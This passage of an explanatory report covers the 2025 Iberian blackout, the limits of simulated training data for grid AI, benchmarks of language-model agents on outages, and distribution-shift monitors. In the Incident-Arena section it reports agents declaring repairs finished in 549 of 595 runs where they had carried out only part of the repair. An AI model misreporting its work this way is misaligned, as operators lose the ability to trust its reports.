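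At 12:32:57 protection equipment disconnected a transformer near Granada, which cut off plants that had been absorbing another 165 megavars. The disconnections in Badajoz and elsewhere followed within about twenty seconds. Spain and Portugal began to lose synchronization with the rest of Europe's grid at 12:33:19, and the last link to France disconnected at 12:33:24, 84 seconds after the rapid rise began. More than 50 million people lost power. Operators had fully restored Portugal's grid by 00:22 the next morning and Spain's by about 04:00.

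ENTSO-E found no single cause. Besides Spain's high voltage limit and the fixed power factors, it pointed to conventional power stations that did not control voltage effectively and to reactors (devices that absorb reactive power) that staff had to connect by hand. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) cites the panel's figures for the south of Spain just before the voltage rose. Renewable plants there were absorbing 2,300 megavars and reactors 1,300, while conventional units absorbed only 74. Reactors with another 2,700 megavars of capacity were unused.

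The automatic defences worked as intended, but engineers had designed them mainly for a shortage of generation, which lowers the grid's frequency. The panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. More spinning generators, which slow changes in frequency, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised with the rest of Europe.

ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) describes the event as the first blackout in continental Europe to involve a cascade of generator disconnections with rising voltage. AI did not cause the blackout, but the blackout is an example of the kind of cascade that the simulated data used to train AI models leave out.

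### Why DC power flow cannot represent this cascade

Consider a line without losses between nodes a and b. Let V be the voltage at each end as a fraction of normal, θ the difference in voltage angle, X the line's reactance, and B its charging, which makes the line supply reactive power as a capacitor does. The full equations are

active power sent from a = Vₐ · V_b · sin θ / X

reactive power drawn at a = (Vₐ² − Vₐ · V_b · cos θ) / X − (B/2) · Vₐ²

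DC power flow sets every voltage to 1 and assumes that the angle is small, so that sin θ is about θ and cos θ about 1. The equations become

active power sent from a = θ / X

reactive power drawn at a = −B/2

The second line is now a constant, and simulators drop it. The voltage can't rise because it is 1 by assumption.

In such a simulation, the Granada disconnection removes 355 megawatts of generation but has no effect on voltage. The simulated voltage is always 100% of normal, so protection that disconnects a plant at 110% never operates. None of Biswas and Naeini's 60,000 simulated cascades can include an overvoltage disconnection, and more runs of the same simulator would not produce one. They also classify severity only by the number of failed lines, while the Spanish cascade spread through the loss of power plants.

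A model trained on overload simulations may even learn to treat lightly loaded lines as a sign of safety, when they can push the voltage dangerously high. The reactive power a line uses grows with the square of the current, while the amount it supplies by charging stays about the same. Suppose a line supplies 100 megavars by charging and uses 150 at full load, so it absorbs 50 overall. At half load it uses only 37.5 and supplies the remaining 62.5 to the grid, which raises the voltage. ENTSO-E lists falling line loads among the causes of the blackout in Spain.

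A controller trained on DC simulations would have the same problem. It would learn to cut off customers early, because doing so relieves overloaded lines. In a simulation by Albustami and Taha that reproduces the Spanish cascade, emergency cuts in demand raised the voltage at the remaining plants to as much as 131% of normal, and those plants disconnected too.

Using the full equations does not solve the problem if the rules for disconnecting equipment stay the same.

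| Simulation | How it calculates loads | What makes a component fail |
|---|---|---|
| Jhun and colleagues | Counts shortest routes | Too much load |
| Biswas and Naeini | DC power flow | Too much load |
| Sevak and colleagues | Full power flow | Too much load, or voltage below 80% |

Sevak and colleagues' simulator could calculate that a voltage had become too high, but it had no rule for disconnecting anything in response. They acknowledge that it also leaves out operators' actions and hidden faults in protection equipment.

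### What better training data would cost

Adding an overvoltage rule to a full power flow simulation would be an easy improvement, but probably not enough, because a power flow calculation describes a grid that has settled and the Spanish grid had no time to do so. Albustami and Taha report that the voltage at Granada rose by 16 to 17 kilovolts in about a minute, while the panel's static models reproduced only 3 to 4 kilovolts of that rise.

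Dynamic simulation models how voltages, controls and protection equipment behave from moment to moment. Albustami and Taha used it on a 2,000-node test grid in which 26 renewable plants had overvoltage protection. They simulated the plants reducing their output by 708 megawatts over 48 seconds, as large and small plants in Spain had done. The first plant disconnected after 15 seconds, and the region separated from the rest of the grid 4 seconds later. They then changed one condition at a time.

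| Change | Plants disconnected before separation | Time from first disconnection to separation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 4.1 seconds |
| Output does not fall | 0 | No separation |
| Plants adjust reactive power to the voltage | 0 | No separation |
| Grid keeps the absorption of disconnected plants | 6 | 40.0 seconds |
| Protection acts after 0.05 seconds instead of about 1 | 26 | 2.3 seconds |

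The fourth row is good evidence that the loss of absorption drove the cascade, since the same disconnections did far less damage without that loss. The simulation does not exactly reproduce the Spanish event, though. Albustami and Taha added surplus reactive power and weakened the links to the rest of the grid to create similar conditions. The first plant to disconnect in the simulation was in Seville, rather than in Granada as in the real event, and it disconnected about 40 seconds too early.

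Computing time is an obstacle, but not the largest. For 74 possible triggering events on this grid, simulating the first second or two took an average of 64 or 151 seconds of processor time per event, depending on the protection settings. At that rate, 30,000 runs would take 22 to 52 days on one processor core, or less than a day on a hundred cores. Simulating each cascade to its end would take longer.

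The simulation can also break down along with the grid. With fast protection, 16 of the 74 runs stopped partway through the cascade. A developer who discards unfinished runs would remove many of the worst cascades from the training data.

Protection settings are harder to obtain than computing time. When the Granada transformer disconnected, the voltage on its 400-kilovolt side was 417.9 kilovolts, within the permitted range. But the protection measured the 220-kilovolt side, where the transformer's fixed ratio made the voltage higher relative to normal, and was set to trip without delay at 110% of normal. A simulator with the right network voltages but the wrong transformer ratio would have missed the first disconnection.

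Official rules are a poor guide to the settings that determine when equipment actually disconnects. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* reports that at least ten disconnections did not comply with requirements, and that the panel could not establish the cause of most disconnections in the third group, which removed 928 megawatts. Grid operators also had little information about small rooftop solar systems, some of which disconnected as the voltage rose.

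A developer can vary the unknown settings between simulations so that the model learns from many possible grids. But if each of 26 plants has just two possible settings, there are 67 million combinations, and a random sample may miss the dangerous ones. Albustami and Taha instead give each unknown setting a range. If the worst case in that range leaves a plant no safety margin, their method labels the data insufficient instead of labeling the plant safe.

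Records of real blackouts include the actual settings and operators' actions, but they take investigators a long time to assemble. The panel's first report on the Iberian blackout drew on more than 300 gigabytes of data and involved over 75 experts, according to heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations*. Some information from Spanish companies was still missing from that report, as Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* notes. The final report came eleven months after the blackout. The panel recommends setting standard rules for sharing data and taking a snapshot of the grid model immediately after any major incident, which would make the next reconstruction easier.

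All that work yields one cascade. Balkan Green Energy News reported in April 2026 that ENTSO-E had since attributed a blackout in North Macedonia to overvoltage as well, but two events are far too few to train a model. They are more useful as tests of the simulator. If the simulator can't reproduce a rise in voltage that disconnects one plant after another, a model trained on its output can't learn about such cascades.

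An operator may not need a learned model to predict this kind of cascade. Albustami and Taha's own method uses the physical equations to calculate whether the next event would push the voltage at any plant past its protection limit. On four smaller test grids, it flagged all 55 events that led to further disconnections within a second, with only 5 false alarms. It was much worse at predicting how far a cascade would spread, and they have tested it only against simulations.

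In the Iberian blackout, a warning before the first disconnection would have been more useful than an accurate forecast of the blackout's final size. Biswas and Naeini's model needs data from four steps of a cascade to reach its reported accuracy. In Spain, the third group of disconnections began only about two seconds before the grid started to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe, and the panel judged manual voltage control too slow throughout the last 38 seconds.

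## Testing language-model agents on cascading outages

The grid models in the previous sections learned about outages only from grid data. A general-purpose language model has also learned from manuals, textbooks and accounts of past failures, so it might recognize a kind of breakdown that its operator has never recorded. In Biswas and Naeini's cascade predictor, the language model only helped to sort cascades by severity. An *agent* is a program that lets a language model read measurements, run calculations and issue commands, choosing each step after seeing the result of the last.

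Most tests of agents on outages use cloud software, because engineers can break it on purpose at little cost. A large website consists of dozens of small programs, or services, that call one another over a network, so a fault in one service can make others fail.

### How the tests work

Researchers start a copy of the software, simulate customers using it, and introduce a fault such as a wrong network setting. The agent can read measurements, error logs and traces, which show the path of each request through the services. In some tests the agent only has to name the cause, often from recorded data, while in others it also has to repair the running system.

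Three early benchmarks set the pattern:

- In OpenRCA, an agent receives recordings of 335 failures and must identify the faulty component, the reason or the starting time to within a minute, or a combination of these. The best model originally solved about 11%, according to *Beyond Microservices* (2026).
- ITBench, from IBM, includes repairs to live systems. Jha and colleagues (2025), in *ITBench*, reported that agents resolved 11.4% of its reliability problems.
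- AIOpsLab, from Microsoft Research, covers detecting a fault, locating it, diagnosing its cause and repairing it, as *RIVA* (2026) explains.

Scores have risen a lot since then. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (Gopal and Krishnan, 2026) gives recent results for OpenRCA. Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA* (2026) turns ITBench into 59 recorded incidents, and an agent gets no credit for an incident if it misses any root cause. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines 90 cases from eight public datasets into a benchmark called RCAtlas.

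Three newer benchmarks use live systems. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests diagnosis and repair together, *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) checks whether repairs last, and *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduces many overlapping faults.

| Benchmark | What the agent must do | Best result | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRCA | Identify the component, reason or time, as requested | 34–47%, depending on the dataset | DeepSeek-V3 |
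| ITBench-AA | Name every root cause and nothing else | 47% | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| RCAtlas | Put a root cause first in its list | 89% | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| SREGym | Diagnose and repair the fault | 61% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Incident-Arena | Make a safe repair that lasts | 64% | GPT-6 Astra |
| SRE-Marathon | Group the alerts, then locate and repair about 60 faults | 41 of 100 points | Kimi K2.5 |

The rows are not directly comparable because the tasks and models differ. RCAtlas has the highest score partly because an agent only has to name the right component, not give the reason for the fault or its time. Bi and colleagues also left out recordings with several faults and recordings in which neither a language model nor an automatic check could find evidence of the fault. Even so, the best statistical method scored only 39% on the same cases.

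### One cascade, step by step

Bi and colleagues followed several agents through an outage in a demonstration online shop. The shop's frontend receives customers' requests and calls the cart service, which calls the inventory service.

1. A fault disconnected the inventory service's network address from the running programs behind it.
2. The cart service could no longer reach inventory, and its error rate rose from 1.7% to 32.5%.
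3. The frontend, which depends on the cart, began returning errors to customers.

The inventory service itself reported no errors, because requests had stopped reaching it.

All the agents used the same small model, GPT-6 Luna. One agent could write its own database queries. It saw that the cart was failing, then searched the logs and found 1,291 messages about refused connections to inventory. It then checked inventory's traffic, which had dropped from about 1,450 requests a minute to none, and correctly named inventory as the origin of the outage.

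Two agents with more rigid designs blamed the cart. One used a fixed procedure that did not include reading the logs. The other followed the chain of calls but checked only services still receiving requests. Two statistical methods missed the origin because they look for rising measurements, so they ranked inventory's falling traffic second to last among 373 measurements.

In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) found similar mistakes in a study of 5,000 agent runs. In the failed runs they examined closely, agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6 took silence or missing data as a sign of health 30% of the time, and agents using Qwen 3.5 Plus 44% of the time. Agents also often blamed a service with conspicuous symptoms instead of the quieter one that had caused them.

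Longer chains were harder for the weaker model. With Qwen, the same agent's accuracy fell from 85.5% when the fault was two steps from the visible symptom to 57.1% when it was five steps away. With Sonnet, it was 88.2% at two steps and 85.7% at five. Judging by the percentages, only about 21 cases had five steps, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Even when the agents named the right origin, they did not fully trace how the failure had spread. Their average F1 score for the links between services never exceeded 0.67.

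### Familiar faults and new ones

Clark and colleagues sorted SREGym's 90 problems into three groups. They took 34 from AIOpsLab and ITBench, made 43 more by putting similar faults into other applications or components, and created 13 with new types of failure, such as faulty disks and self-sustaining overloads. The table shows how often each agent both diagnosed and repaired the fault. The last column gives the results when the researchers also introduced brief, unrelated disturbances.

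| Agent | From earlier benchmarks | Similar faults elsewhere | New types of failure | New types, with disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 59% | 18% | 10% |
| Claude Code, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61% | 71% | 28% | 49% |
| Codex, with GPT-5.4 | 58% | 61% | 15% | 18% |

Moving familiar faults to other software made little difference to the agents' performance, and two of the three did better. This is an advantage over models fitted to one system, such as the power flow models whose errors grew a hundredfold when the grid lost a line. But the agents' success rate fell by more than half on the new types of failure.

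The evidence for that drop is limited. Each agent attempted the 13 new problems only three times, and Claude Code did much better on them with the disturbances, which should have made them harder. The failures were also new to the benchmarks but probably not to the language models, whose training likely covered them because engineers have written about faulty disks and self-sustaining overloads for years. The agents may have done worse because evidence of the failures was harder to find, rather than because the failures were unfamiliar. There is even less evidence on cascades that nobody has described before, since none of these benchmarks is designed to create one.

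One of the new problems involves a feedback loop in a hotel-booking application. The application waits only 50 milliseconds for an answer before it tries again, up to 30 times. When a brief shortage of processor time delays the answers, the retries slow the system further, and the overload continues after the shortage ends. The application receives 3,000 requests a second, so it produces up to 90,000 retries a second if every attempt fails.

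In SREGym's problems of this kind, a bad setting combines with a limit on computing capacity that produces no error message. The agents usually found the bad setting but almost never the limit, and none worked out how the two interacted. Some still restored service by correcting the setting and restarting the affected programs.

The agents often repaired a system without correctly diagnosing the fault. On the new types of failure without disturbances, Claude Code repaired the system in 74% of runs but diagnosed the fault correctly in only 38%. Repair without diagnosis may work for cloud software, where restarting a program is easy and often clears the problem, but a grid operator can't black out a region and restart it to see whether that helps.

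### What general knowledge leaves out

An agent may understand outages in general but not know what normal readings look like on a particular system. The best OpenRCA scores in the table came from an agent that received a file of rules for handling faults. Gopal and Krishnan point out that it scored only 10% to 16% without the file.

They also tested whether such knowledge transfers. From labelled failures in one deployment of an application, they derived rules for interpreting its measurements. Giving these rules to an agent working on a second deployment, with the same layout and types of fault, raised its score from 14.1% to 35.9%. Rules based only on the names of the faults and measurements raised it to 19.2%, so most of the useful knowledge came from past failures, which an operator facing a new kind of cascade would not have.

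An outage can also cut off the agent's data or tools, and these benchmarks hardly test for that. One SREGym problem disables a monitoring component together with a service that customers use, but it tests whether the agent deals with the more urgent fault first. Incident-Arena blocks most internet access but keeps the agent's connection to its language model open. A real blackout could break that connection, and the agent would stop working.

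### Several faults at once

Twelve of Incident-Arena's 20 tasks contain more than one fault. In 595 runs on these tasks, agents carried out only part of the necessary repair, and in 549 of those they declared the job finished. Only 15 of the 595 passed.

Across all the tasks, agents took every action in the reference solution in 1,638 runs, but only 59% of those runs passed. About half of the failures occurred because the agent stopped before the system had recovered, for example while a backlog of requests was still slowing the system down. Nearly all the others failed a safety check, often because the agent made a further change that undid its success.

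Fu and colleagues cite a separate test on live databases in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of faults and the best automated system 17.9%. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) concludes that operators should give an agent more authority only when tests with that authority show that systems recover with acceptable side effects.

SRE-Marathon comes closest to reproducing the workload of a control room during a major breakdown. Over an hour, Tian and colleagues introduced about 60 faults, with roughly six active at any time, and activated the agent every two minutes. Several agents grouped the alerts well, but none repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were still active. A simple rule-based program with no language model scored 33.5 points, more than all but one of the agents. With one agent, customers had 50% more failed or slow requests than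 if it had done nothing.

That test used inexpensive models, so stronger ones might do better. Its faults also started independently of one another. In a cascade, a correct early repair can prevent later failures, which this test did not measure.

### Operating a power grid

On a power grid, an agent can run a physical calculation instead of guessing. *GridMind* (Jin and Kim, 2025) connects language models to solvers that calculate optimal power flow and check the N-1 rule. The language model interprets an engineer's request and chooses the calculation, and the solver produces the numbers. On standard test grids, the answers were correct with every language model tested. After an outage, the solver can use the new grid layout, so the agent can avoid the errors that surrogates make when a line fails. The agent still has to choose a suitable solver and give it the right data.

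An agent can also use a solver to check its own repairs. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes one called GridDebugAgent, built on the older model GPT-4o and tested on 39 failures in grids of 14 to 57 nodes. In one example, it disconnects a line, runs a power flow calculation and finds the voltage too high at two nodes. It then lowers the generators' settings and repeats the calculation to confirm that the voltages are back within limits.

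*PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026) tests whether agents can find dangerous double outages on a 39-node grid with a limited number of calculations. The scoring penalizes an agent for calling a dangerous outage safe. It also separately counts the dangerous outages that the agent confirmed with the solver, which matters because a language model can name a plausible outage without checking it. The first version uses DC power flow and checks only for overloaded lines, so an agent could get a perfect score and still miss a cascade like Spain's.

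*PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (2026) uses dynamic simulation instead. The agent estimates how the grid will respond to several faults, simulates the most critical ones and compares the results with its estimates. It then looks for a way to stabilize the grid after the destabilizing fault. In the runs that finished, the agent consistently found that the same remedy was essential and that another did not work alone. But the benchmark supplies the faults, the simulator and the possible remedies. It does not test whether an agent could use broad knowledge to suspect an overvoltage cascade and ask for a simulation that includes the right protection settings.

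Speed also limits what an agent can do. In Bi and colleagues' tests, a fast and accurate combination of agent and model took 45 seconds to identify the cause of a software fault, and the most accurate one took 277 seconds. Spain's final collapse took 84 seconds, so stopping it was a job for automatic controls and protection. An agent would have had more time during the half hour of power swings beforehand, and hours to help restore power afterwards.

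## Noticing that conditions have changed and updating the model in time

A system may pass many tests and still meet a breakdown that nobody tested for. An operator therefore needs a monitor, a program that raises an alarm when conditions no longer match the training data. Someone must also be able to update or replace the model before its errors do serious harm.

### What a monitor can measure

The simplest monitor measures how far each new input lies from the training data. A common measure, the Mahalanobis distance, counts standard deviations from the training average and accounts for correlations between inputs. It can flag low demand on a freezing day even when each value is ordinary on its own.

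Another kind of monitor compares the predictions of several models trained on different samples of the data. The models usually agree where they had many training examples, so disagreement suggests an unfamiliar case.

Drift tests look for lasting changes in the inputs or in the model's errors. The standard one is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, from 1954. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, write it as

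gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + eₜ − ν − k)

Here eₜ is the latest error, ν is the usual average error and k is the slack. Suppose a demand forecast is usually off by 1.4%, the slack is 1 percentage point, and the alarm sounds when g passes 6. A day with a 2% error adds nothing to g. If errors jump to 4.8%, each day adds 2.4, and the alarm sounds on the third day.

A monitor can also apply physical checks, such as the load limit on each line, to live readings as well as to predictions.

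The table applies these monitors to three dangers in the town with three power lines. In each case, the next line failure will cause a blackout.

| Monitor | Demand reaches 205 | Unrecorded maintenance, demand 170 | Limit lowered to 90, demand 185 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the 46 records | Alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| Disagreement about lost demand | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| Drift in errors | Only after a blackout | Only after a blackout | Only after a blackout |
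| Physical checks | Alarm | Alarm if it measures each line's load | Alarm if someone enters the new limit |

The models all predict that nothing will be lost. But during maintenance, two lines carry 85 units each instead of three carrying 57, so a monitor with the right sensors could raise an alarm before any line fails.

### Detection rate, false alarm rate and AUROC

The *detection rate* is the share of changed cases that set off an alarm, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of normal cases that do. Lowering the alarm threshold raises both. The *AUROC* summarizes all possible thresholds in one number, the chance that a random changed case ranks above a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the tipping-point model TipPFN averaged 0.86 with two examples.

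A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many changed cases. If the scores of unchanged and changed cases follow normal distributions with equal spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 catches only half of the changed cases at a false alarm rate of 1%.

### Detecting a change that nobody specified

Most of the evidence on unknown shifts comes from image recognition, so it is better evidence about the methods than about any particular grid. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a classifier on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A distance-based detector had an AUROC of 0.537 at flagging the dogs as unfamiliar, barely better than guessing. The classifier had not been trained to tell cats from dogs, so its internal representations of the two overlapped.

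Scores based on a classifier's own uncertainty also did badly. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, they missed over 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. Li and colleagues also tested a method that, like comparing several models, measures uncertainty about which model is right. It got worse as the training data grew, because more data left the candidate models less room to differ.

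An operator can't solve this by picking the top detector on a public benchmark. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) compared seven detectors on 17 image datasets, and the ranking changed from one dataset to another. At the same 95% setting, every detector missed at least 89% of unfamiliar images on its worst dataset. Combining three scores, and rejecting an image if any one of them was unusual, reduced the average share missed by one detector from 38% to 29%.

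Mittag and colleagues tested eight detectors on nine kinds of fault in a task closer to infrastructure control, in which a learned controller lands a simulated spacecraft. Several detectors were good at spotting corrupted readings and sudden switches in conditions. Delayed readings and changes in the effects of the controller's actions were much harder to detect. Both could occur in a control room, for instance when an hour-old meter reading looks normal or a command to cut demand has less effect than usual.

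Even a correct alarm may not show what to do next. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that standard detectors separated several kinds of unfamiliar image from familiar ones, but gave the different kinds very similar scores. Estimating how much accuracy a model has lost is also difficult. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested ten estimation methods on 29 datasets. They worked on some shifts, such as artificial image corruptions, but not on all complex real-world ones.

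Some of these limits are mathematical. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves that no method can learn to detect every kind of unfamiliar case, because some look just like familiar ones. Unrecorded maintenance at a demand of 170 is such a case. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that detection can remain impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar cases never overlap, because a finite set of records doesn't reveal where the boundary lies. Detection becomes learnable if a known minimum distance separates the two groups. That may help explain why detectors often do well on benchmarks, where the unfamiliar images can be very different from the familiar ones. A power grid doesn't guarantee such a distance, because demand can pass a threshold one unit at a time.

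### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a monitor checks a grid every hour and has a false alarm rate of 1%. A year has 8,760 hours, so it will raise about 88 false alarms. If one real breakdown occurs that year and the monitor catches it, roughly one alarm in 90 is real. In general, if b is the share of checks made during a breakdown, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate,

share of alarms that are real = d·b / (d·b + f·(1 − b))

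The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for half of the alarms to be real. At that rate, the detector with an AUROC of 0.95 would catch only about 9% of breakdowns in a single check.

Checking more often produces more false alarms. At a false alarm rate of 1% per check, a monitor that checks every minute raises more than 5,000 false alarms a year. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), a paper on detecting when a language model starts producing made-up information, expresses this rate as the average wait between false alarms. A 1% rate means an average of 100 checks between false alarms, or about four days for an hourly monitor.

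Whether this many false alarms is acceptable depends on how operators respond to an alarm. If one alarm in 90 is real, a response is worthwhile only if it prevents at least 90 times as much harm when the alarm is real as it causes each time. Starting a reserve generator might meet that standard, but disconnecting a district probably would not.

EDF directly limits the number of alarms. Its system TAMIS, described in *From Benchmarks to Production* (Vautier, Caron and colleagues, 2026), compares each day's production forecasts with three years of history. It ranks the anomalies and emails only the top few to experts, because people stop paying attention to long lists. This suits next-day plans, because someone has time to correct them.

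### How quickly a monitor can be sure

A monitor can reduce false alarms by accumulating evidence over many readings, as CUSUM does, but this takes time. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, derive a limit for the case where false alarms are rare and readings are independent:

shortest average delay ≈ ln(average number of readings between false alarms) / D

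D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence of the change each new reading provides on average. If readings follow a normal distribution and their mean moves by s standard deviations, D is s²/2. The table gives the shortest delay for a monitor that averages one false alarm a year.

| Size of the shift | One reading per hour | One reading per second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | 73 hours | 138 seconds |
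| 1 standard deviation | 18 hours | 35 seconds |
| 3 standard deviations | 2 hours | 4 seconds |

Frequent readings shorten the delay a lot if each adds new information. But grid readings taken a second apart are strongly correlated, so real delays would usually be longer than those in the last column.

Some operators may want to limit the chance of ever having a false alarm. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) does this with a betting scheme. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that conditions have changed, at odds that give no advantage if they haven't. Without a change, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, so the monitor sounds the alarm at 20. The scheme compares every reading with a fixed set of reference data, because a monitor that keeps adding new readings to its reference data can come to treat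 the changed conditions as normal.

Liu and colleagues prove that under such a lifetime limit, the delay in detecting a shift must grow with the logarithm of the time before the shift, even if the monitor is given an exact description of the shift in advance. After 4,000 to 8,000 ordinary readings, their method still detected shifts two to five times faster than earlier methods of this type.

### Prediction intervals that adjust themselves

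A system can widen its stated uncertainty when it starts to make mistakes, instead of raising an alarm. *Conformal prediction* uses the sizes of a model's past errors to put a range around its forecast. If 90% of past errors were below 800 megawatts, the 90% interval is the forecast plus or minus 800 megawatts. This works if new errors resemble old ones, but they don't after a distribution shift.

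Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, let the interval respond to its own misses:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ · (α − errₜ)

Here α is the target share of misses, and αₜ is the share currently used to set the interval's width. errₜ is 1 if the last outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the steps. With α = 0.1 and the paper's γ of 0.005, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which widens the next interval. Each hit raises αₜ by 0.0005, which narrows the next interval slightly.

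The rule comes with a guarantee that holds for any sequence of outcomes, however the world changes. If αₜ starts at α, then after T predictions

|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α, 1 − α) + γ) / (γT)

For hourly predictions over a year, the bound is about 2 percentage points, so between 8% and 12% of outcomes will fall outside their intervals. That allows up to 181 more misses than the target of 876. Because the bound applies only to the average over the year, the misses may come when they do the most damage.

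Even with the guarantee, the method can miss 23 times in a row during a sudden collapse if it starts from αₜ = 0.1. By then αₜ has fallen below zero, and the interval covers every possible value, so it can't be wrong but gives the operator no basis for a decision. A larger γ shortens the run of misses but makes the intervals less stable in normal times.

Gibbs and Candès tested the rule on stock prices, including those of the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. Its coverage stayed near 90%, while a fixed rule's fell well below that. However, they averaged coverage over 500 trading days, so five misses in one week would lower it by only one percentage point.

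Holding the long-run average very close to its target can make individual intervals worse. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, note that even a perfect forecaster has lucky and unlucky runs. A rule that permits only a fixed surplus or shortage of misses eventually forces the forecaster to compensate for luck with intervals that are too wide or too narrow for current conditions. They prove that a looser constraint, which lets the surplus or shortage drift about as much as it would by chance, avoids this problem.

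A forecaster also can't correct an error until the outcome is known, which takes a day for a forecast of tomorrow. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, El Halabi and Brandt (2026) simulated abrupt shifts with delays of up to 40 steps. Coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the predicted intervals, generally dropped further with longer delays and usually took 100 to 200 steps to recover. Part of that recovery time comes from how they measured coverage. They averaged it over a moving window, 100 predictions long in their main charts, so a burst of misses keeps the average low after the intervals have recovered.

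### Forecasting demand in the 2020 lockdowns

The French lockdown shows how an update can restore a model's accuracy. Obst and colleagues kept the curves of their demand model and gave each one a multiplier that could change from day to day:

loadₜ = θₜ · f(xₜ) + noise

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + random change

Here f(xₜ) stands for the values of the curves and θₜ for their multipliers. A *Kalman filter* estimates the multipliers by correcting them after each observation:

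new θ = old θ + gain × (actual load − forecast)

For a single curve with a value of 1, the gain is P / (P + σ²), where P is the uncertainty about the multiplier and σ² is the variance of the noise. After years of stable demand, P is small. If it is 1% of σ², the filter corrects the multiplier by only about 1% of each error. Obst and colleagues therefore added σ² to P at the start of the lockdown, which raises the gain in this example to about one half. They set the date by hand because it was already known.

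They also used data from Italy, whose lockdown started a week before France's. They measured how the coefficients of an Italian demand model had changed, scaled the changes to French demand and added them to the French model. The table gives average percentage errors.

| Model | September 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
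| Kalman filter | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Kalman filter told of the break | 1.26% | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Correction from Italy | Not used | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Weighted mix of 12 forecasts | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

The correction based on Italy's experience helped most at the start. Over the first two days, the typical error was 3,005 megawatts for the fixed model, 2,674 for the Kalman filter with the break specified and 1,984 for the model with the Italian correction. Later the correction made the forecasts worse, because Italian demand recovered sooner than French demand.

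The combined forecast gave more weight to forecasts that had recently done well. One of the individual forecasts treated every day as a Saturday. It was poor on its own, with an error of 6.09% in the first month, but including it improved the combined forecast because it predicted too little demand while the others predicted too much.

The Kalman filter took about a month to bring errors close to normal. It could not learn much faster because the model treats each half-hour of the day separately, so each part gets only one new observation a day. Some of the recovery came from people settling into new routines, since the fixed model's error also fell after the first month. All the models used observed temperatures instead of forecasts, so errors in live use would have been somewhat higher.

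Results from other countries also suggest that giving a model information about a lockdown helps more than waiting for its effects to appear in the data. Zimmermann and Ziel (2024), in *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models*, forecast demand weeks to a year ahead in 24 European countries. The part of their model that tracks slow changes in the level of demand helped less than usual in many countries during the first lockdowns. Adding information about the lockdowns improved the forecasts.

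### When an update comes too late

Updating worked in France because the new conditions lasted for weeks and the early errors were expensive but survivable. Staff could correct forecasts by hand in the meantime. A faster breakdown doesn't leave time for this. Spain's final collapse took 84 seconds. With one reading per second, a monitor that averages one false alarm a year would need at least 35 of those seconds to detect a shift of one standard deviation. Adaptive intervals that take 100 to 200 steps to recover would still be wrong when the power went out. A larger shift would be quicker to detect, but the model would still have to learn the new conditions from a few seconds of data while they kept changing.

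For breakdowns this fast, engineers have to prepare the response beforehand. The Italian correction was a slower example of this, ready on the first day of the French lockdown. A grid operator could similarly use Jolotia and Pareek's method to compute a correction for each likely outage in advance, then load the right one when a line fails. This would cover only the outages the operator had prepared for.

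For anything else, the operator needs a fallback that does not depend on the model. In the town with three lines, every alarm could trigger a cut in demand to 90 units, which a single line can carry even at the lowered limit. This would prevent a blackout in all three cases in the first table if the alarm came before the line failed. But with 88 false alarms a year, a town that normally uses 170 units would lose almost half its supply about every four days.

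## What happened to driverless taxis when San Francisco lost power

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in San Francisco. When a car's software has low confidence about how to proceed, the car can request help from a remote worker, who usually responds promptly and advises on the safest action but doesn't drive the car. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of the city. Many traffic signals went dark, and the remote workers could not keep up with the cars' requests.

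According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars were already designed to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage. A car sometimes sends a request for a remote worker to confirm that it can cross. Waymo introduced this check as a precaution in its early days and says it worked well during smaller outages.

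### The afternoon and evening of 20 December

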